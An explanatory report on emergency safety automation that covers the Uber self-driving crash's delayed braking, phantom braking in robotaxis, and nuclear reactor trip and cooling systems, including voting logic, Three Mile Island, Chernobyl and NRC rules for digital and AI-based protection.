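The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The computer classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

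Whenever the computer reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Its predictions did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
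|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

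Herzberg was walking from left to right towards the car's lane. Her past positions would have shown this, but the computer kept deleting them.

1.5 seconds before impact, the computer planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far across for that to work, and the computer detected an emergency for the first time. It then held back braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

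### What Uber allowed the computer to do

Uber defined an emergency as one where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. When the computer detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. Uber called this action suppression. It told investigators that it feared false detections would otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

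If the danger remained after that second, the computer braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

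Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, the British research centre Thatcham Research tested a real Volvo with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

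### How much the delay mattered

When the computer detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found in tests that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The impact speeds below are rough estimates based on these figures, and they allow for the car already slowing slightly for a turn.

| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
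|---|---|
| One-second delay (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within both of Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s², with no limit on how fast it builds up | About 18 mph |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s² | The car just stops in time |

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The computer could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and started the gradual slowdown a second earlier. If Uber had also let it brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, the impact would have been about 9 mph slower. The gain is small because, under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, which was longer than the time left. (The last two rows are optimistic, because real brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force.)

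### The operator as the remaining safeguard

Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond while the computer delayed braking. But the car was only 1.2 seconds from Herzberg when the delay began, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react could not have responded before impact, even with an alert at that moment.

The operator could therefore prevent the crash only by noticing the danger before the computer identified an emergency. To stop in time, she had to brake fully at least 1.1 seconds before impact. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she had to notice Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact, or 1.4 seconds before the computer identified the emergency. She also had to decide whether the car would respond by itself, since Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

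An attentive operator might still have avoided the crash. The NTSB found that the streetlights made Herzberg visible and that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond. The operator was looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her, and her phone was streaming a television show.

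The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving.

About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew inattention was a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be.

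### The case for waiting

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. *Vision Zero* (2019) notes that manufacturers of ordinary automatic emergency brakes accept more missed activations to keep false ones extremely rare, partly because sudden braking can cause rear-end crashes.

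Needless braking can also lead people to stop using a system. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, one driver avoided the automation for about a month after an unexplained hard stop on a motorway. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action could be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

However, the 25 rear-end crashes do not show that Uber's cars braked needlessly, since a car waiting at a red light can also be hit from behind. Rear-end crashes are also much less deadly than hitting a pedestrian. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), they are the most common type of crash among human drivers but account for only about 5% of deaths.

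Waiting also helps only if it produces better evidence. Uber's computer detected Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency, but it discarded much of the data it collected in that time. Keeping her past positions could have made the danger clear earlier without making the brake more sensitive to false detections.

Uber's decision not to have the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable is harder to defend than the one-second delay. By that point, the system had spent a second checking the hazard and still identified it as real. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

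After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. It also let braking build up four times as fast. The new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking commands took priority.

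Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. This is some evidence that the delay was unnecessary, though limited, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had changed several things at once. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, so a one-second delay would have mattered much less.

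*Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a false activation is less likely to surprise the driver behind. In Tempe, a car that began braking 3.9 seconds before impact could have stopped with less than a third of its full braking force. This approach still depends on predicting the pedestrian's path early enough.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that usually activates only after several consecutive sensor scans indicate danger. In simulations with objects crossing the road, it braked in 76% of avoidable collisions and falsely in 1.1% of cases that needed no braking. It did much better with a braking vehicle ahead, missing only 75 of about 140,000 avoidable collisions. The brake is meant as a backup to the main driving system, whereas Uber delayed braking in its main system and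 had switched off the backup.

### Phantom braking in driverless cars

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, studied more than 200 crashes that took place in California between December 2021 and November 2023 and involved self-driving cars from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind in nearly half of them, about twice the proportion among human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these crashes to phantom braking.

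A high proportion of rear-end crashes does not by itself show that driverless cars brake needlessly, because they may have fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance and are hit from behind in 25 of them. If driverless cars were hit from behind just as often but had only 25 other crashes, the proportion would rise from a quarter to half. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), an earlier study of crashes in California, found that automated vehicles were hit from behind in 73% of their crashes.

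It is also hard to establish why a car braked. Land Line reports that in about half the crashes in Cummings's study, the car detected objects that did not exist, while in only 10% it failed to detect something. But in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings calls the cause of phantom braking a mystery.

Her comparison of overall crash rates is even weaker. In it, Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, average human drivers had 224, and drivers for services such as Uber had nearly 1,400. Land Line notes that the differences are not statistically significant. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that about half of all crashes go unreported, while self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025. Both facts make driverless cars look worse by comparison.

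The companies often blame "inattentive following" by the driver behind. Waymo's 2020 data support this in some cases. In eight of the rear-end crashes, its car had stopped or was slowing gradually, and most of the impacts were at less than 6 mph. But even when the driver behind follows too closely, the car ahead may also have braked for no reason. In March 2025 NHTSA was investigating Zoox because its cars had braked unexpectedly and other vehicles had hit them from behind.

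Injuries inside the cars are harder to blame on other drivers. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace records that TechCrunch examined. A contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

### Braking with nobody in the driver's seat

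Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so its cars cannot leave emergency braking to an operator. If they delayed braking as Uber's car did, a pedestrian would have no protection until the delay ended. The injuries to test drivers suggest that Waymo's cars still sometimes brake too hard, although they do not show how often.

Waymo's crash record suggests that it has struck a much better balance than Uber did. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research, which covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver. In that research, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers did, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, and Axios points out that companies report data too differently for anyone to compare their safety claims reliably.

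Other vehicles still often hit Waymo's cars from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 48 such cases among the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of them, was moving in 13, and was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six. The 19 crashes in the last two groups are the ones where unexpected braking is most likely to have played a part, but the counts do not show how many it caused.

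## Reactor trip and emergency cooling: protective actions that operators may not stop

Uber's test car delayed braking for a second in case the danger was not real, but a nuclear reactor's protection system acts without waiting for its operators to agree. A needless shutdown mainly costs money, while a late one can destroy the reactor.

The system can stop the nuclear chain reaction (a reactor trip, or scram) and start emergency equipment such as the pumps that inject cooling water. The reactor still needs cooling after a trip because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. In a reactor that normally produces 2,700 megawatts of heat, that is about 160 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries it away.

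### From set point to trip

Sensors measure quantities such as the reactor's power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and each has a set point, the threshold at which the protection system acts. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To trip the reactor, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A power failure also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down.

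According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), each set point must be far enough from normal operation to make a needless activation unlikely, and far enough from the safety limit for the system to act in time. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the normal pressure in the second reactor was 2,155 pounds per square inch, and the reactor tripped at 2,355.

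Every protective function must start automatically, but operators must also be able to start it by hand. They can therefore trip the reactor before any measurement reaches its set point. The NRC can safely allow this because a mistaken manual trip usually causes only a needless shutdown.

### How voting trades misses for false trips

The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single sensor. A reactor has several channels for each important quantity, each with its own sensor and electronics, and it trips when enough of them send a trip signal.

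Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to call for a trip when the reactor needs one, and a 1% chance of calling for one when it does not. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

| Channels that must agree | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

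With two channels, the designer can make missed dangers rarer only by making false trips more common, or the reverse. Two-of-three voting makes both rare. If each channel independently has a 0.01 probability of failing to detect a danger, the system misses it only when at least two channels fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Two-of-four voting misses a danger only if at least three channels fail, but any of six pairs of channels can cause a false trip, compared with three pairs in two-of-three voting.

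The fourth channel also helps with maintenance. If technicians disconnect one of four channels to test it, the other three can still use two-of-three voting. If they disconnect one of three, the system must either require both remaining channels to signal a trip, which raises the chance of a miss to 2%, or trip on a signal from either one, which raises the chance of a false trip to 2%.

### What a false trip costs

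The average US reactor had several unplanned trips a year in the early 1980s and now has less than one. Many of these trips are correct responses to failed equipment, so the rate of false trips is even lower. The NRC increases its oversight of a reactor that has more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months.

If a trip stops a 1,000-megawatt plant for two days and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner loses about $1.9 million in sales. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 500 times as much, not counting the value of the reactor. An owner can therefore tolerate many false trips to prevent one such accident. But trips also carry risk, because each one disturbs the plant and makes it depend on its cooling equipment.

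### When channels fail together

The voting table assumes that the channels fail independently. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all four sensors, or a fire may damage all their cables. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing to call for a trip, and 5% of these failures have a cause that disables every channel. The chance of such a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, however many channels there are.

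| Channels that must agree | Miss, independent failures | Miss, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Two of four | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |

The four-channel system now misses about 127 times as often and has lost most of its advantage. A fifth identical channel would hardly help. A backup of a different design would help much more, even if it failed 1% of the time, because the chance of both systems failing would be only about 0.000005. But if the backup also tripped the reactor falsely 1% of the time, the total chance of a false trip would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.011. Designers can reduce the chance of a false trip by setting the backup to act later, though it then protects the reactor more slowly.

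Twice within four days in February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey signaled a trip, but neither of two circuit breakers opened. Either one would have been enough to trip the reactor. These were common-cause failures, since poor maintenance had affected both breakers. Each time, the operators tripped the reactor by hand. Because a reactor that fails to trip could rupture its cooling system, the NRC set up a task force to study what the failures meant for other plants.

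Software makes this problem harder. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains that software fails because of design errors, so its failures are not random like those of worn-out hardware. Four computers running the same program can make the same mistake at the same moment, as the flight computers did on Qantas Flight 72.

For this reason the NRC does not accept a calculated failure rate as sufficient proof that a protection system is reliable. It requires that no single failure can prevent the system from acting. Its reviewers also assume that equipment that has not passed the required tests will work or fail, whichever would do harm, and that one random failure occurs in the safety system itself.

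### Once begun, the action runs to completion

A protective action often changes the measurement that triggered it. If low pressure starts the emergency pumps, the water they inject may raise the pressure back above the set point. Unless a rule kept them running, the pumps would then stop, the pressure would fall, and the cycle would repeat.

Designers prevent this with a "seal-in", a latch that keeps the command active after the original signal ends. The NRC's reviewers check for seal-ins under IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard also requires a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition asked whether this requirement allowed a system to stop automatically, and the committee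 clarified the text.

The US rule keeps a protective action going even if the signal that triggered it comes and goes, but it does not stop an operator from deliberately switching off a pump. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is stricter. It states that operators should be able to start safety functions but not to "negate a correct safety system action". For the first 30 minutes, they should be unable to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

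### The first 30 minutes

The 30 minutes come from a convention that the owner's safety analysis for a plant may not rely on operators doing anything during this period. Automatic systems must therefore be large enough to cope alone for that long. For example, a pump that injects 1,000 gallons a minute needs a supply of at least 30,000 gallons.

ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation.

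Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault begins. In simulator tests, operators need 11 minutes to diagnose the fault and another 5 to start a pump, so they finish at minute 17. The safety analysis must still allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, so it cannot count on them to begin starting the pump before minute 31 or finish before minute 36. If the pump must start by minute 45, manual control is acceptable, with 9 minutes to spare. If it must start by minute 25, the owner should make it automatic, even though the test crews would have been fast enough. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the analysis must use 40 instead of 30, and the operators would finish at minute 46, one minute after the minute-45 deadline.

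The convention varies between regulators and situations:

| Situation | Time before the analysis may count on people |
|---|---|
| Control room, ONR | About 30 minutes after the operators receive an indication |
| Control room, western European regulators' association | 30 minutes after the fault begins, with exceptions that need justification |
| Work elsewhere in the plant, International Atomic Energy Agency | 60 minutes, as an example |
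| Estimates of overall accident probability, ONR | A realistic estimate, with no fixed minimum |

ONR also allows shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already operating the crane and only has to stop it. If an older plant cannot meet the convention, its owner must show why automation is not reasonably practicable and why the operators would have enough time.

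The American approach has moved away from fixed times. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the American Nuclear Society's (ANS) 1984 criteria as simple timing requirements for deciding early in a design whether operators or automatic systems should start a safety function. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives methods for calculating and validating time limits for particular actions. These limits can fit a plant better, but they depend more on how closely the tests resemble a real emergency, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not resemble one closely enough.

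### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically and was working. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reconstructed the accident in its report later that year.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of the water escape. The reactor tripped eight seconds after the pumps stopped. The pressure then fell, but the valve stuck open and the reactor kept losing water. About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

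Two and a half minutes later, the operators switched off one of these pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They thought the reactor had too much water because the level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally contains a cushion of steam to control the pressure. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because without the cushion they would lose control of the pressure.

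In fact the reactor had too little water. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so escaping water flowed through it. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressuriser. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core.

The operators also believed the relief valve had closed. A light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperature readings. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

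After 2 hours and 22 minutes, the operators closed another valve to stop the leak. By then much of the core had been without water, and about half of it eventually melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in its early stages. But it also blamed their training, their procedures and the control room, and it found that the industry had already been warned. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling as the pressuriser level rose. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to alert its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, likewise found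 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than equipment.

ONR's present rule would probably have prevented the operators' mistake. They reduced the flow less than five minutes into the accident, while the pressure was still low enough to require emergency cooling. The seal-in rule would not have helped, because they acted deliberately.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the reactor's pumps. Before the accident began, they had disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked several automatic trips, including one that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped.

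The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group at first treated these steps as serious violations that had helped cause the accident. In 1992, with more information, it concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling and interfering with the protection settings had neither caused the accident nor determined its scale, and that the rules had allowed the operators to block the turbine trip. It now put much more weight on the reactor's design.

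The emergency shutdown itself probably helped set off the final surge in the unstable reactor. The control rods had graphite sections below the parts that absorbed neutrons. When the operators pressed the shutdown button with nearly all the rods withdrawn, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. The water had been absorbing some neutrons, so the power there rose before the absorbing part of each rod could reduce it.

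Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence for preventing operators from overriding protection systems than it first appears. A ban on disabling the trips would not have corrected the flaw in the control rods, and an earlier automatic trip would have inserted the same rods. The usual argument for letting the automatic system act first assumes that shutting down is safe, which was not always true of this reactor.

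### The case for letting operators intervene

Emergency cooling can do harm if it starts when the reactor has lost no water. The pumps may fill the pressuriser and force water out through the relief valve. If the valve then sticks open, the safety system has caused the kind of leak it is meant to counter. An operator who recognises the false activation can prevent this by stopping the pumps.

ONR allows for some of these problems. If a safety system does not work properly, operators may intervene at once to restore it or bring the plant to a safe state. They may also act early for commercial reasons, as long as they cannot undo the work of a correctly functioning system. But ONR counts a system as responding correctly while a protection signal calls for it to act, and a faulty set of sensors can keep sending that signal. Voting among sensors makes this unlikely, though a common-cause failure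 could still prevent operators from intervening when they were right to do so.

The changes made after Three Mile Island were a compromise that still let operators stop emergency injection, but under stricter conditions. Between April and July 1979, the NRC issued nine bulletins to operating plants and sought changes to emergency procedures and operator training. Operators of reactors like the one at Three Mile Island had to leave emergency injection running until the cooling water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point, with limited exceptions. A high pressuriser level was no longer sufficient reason to stop it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the temperature and pressure readings needed to apply such a rule, but would have had to work out the boiling point themselves.

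The NRC also had the owners of these reactors change two set points. The reactor would trip at 2,300 pounds per square inch instead of 2,355, and the relief valve would open at 2,450 instead of 2,255. At Three Mile Island, the valve had opened before the reactor tripped. With the new settings, the trip would come first and often make opening the valve unnecessary. The NRC accepted more trips so that the valve would open less often and have fewer chances to stick.

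### Digital and AI-based protection

In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. Under the existing rules, recent designs must meet the 1991 edition, while older plants may follow earlier standards or the terms of their original licences. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that the new edition adds a clause that would require designers to address any common-cause failure that could disable or weaken a safety function. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 30 October 2026 as the publication date for the final rule.

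The proposal lets designers use a different kind of backup, use other design measures, or argue that the failure is very unlikely or would do little harm. This avoids the false trips and expense of an unnecessary backup. But it also relies on designers to judge the likelihood of faults they have not found, and Airbus misjudged that for the algorithm that failed on Qantas Flight 72. The NRC continued to work on the problem, releasing two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026).

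NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide published with the proposal, defines a predictable and repeatable safety system as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs under the same conditions and responds at times that designers can define in advance from known relationships. NRC (2011) had already listed deterministic behaviour as a fundamental principle, along with redundancy, independence, and diversity and defence in depth.

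The draft does not mention AI, but its definition would affect AI systems. A neural network that kept learning while it protected a reactor would not meet the definition, because its response to the same readings could change. A network that had stopped learning could give the same output every time, but designers would still have to explain the relationships behind its responses. Voting among four copies of the network would give little protection against flaws they all share.

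The NRC published a strategic plan for AI in September 2025, according to the agency's summary of its work. Nuclear Engineering International describes an assessment of gaps in the agency's guides, which found that those on safety software were adequate for AI but might need additional guidance. Plants could more easily use AI in their ordinary controls, where a separate conventional protection system could still trip the reactor if the AI made a mistake. This resembles run-time assurance in aircraft, and it works only if the protection system does not depend on the AI for its measurements.
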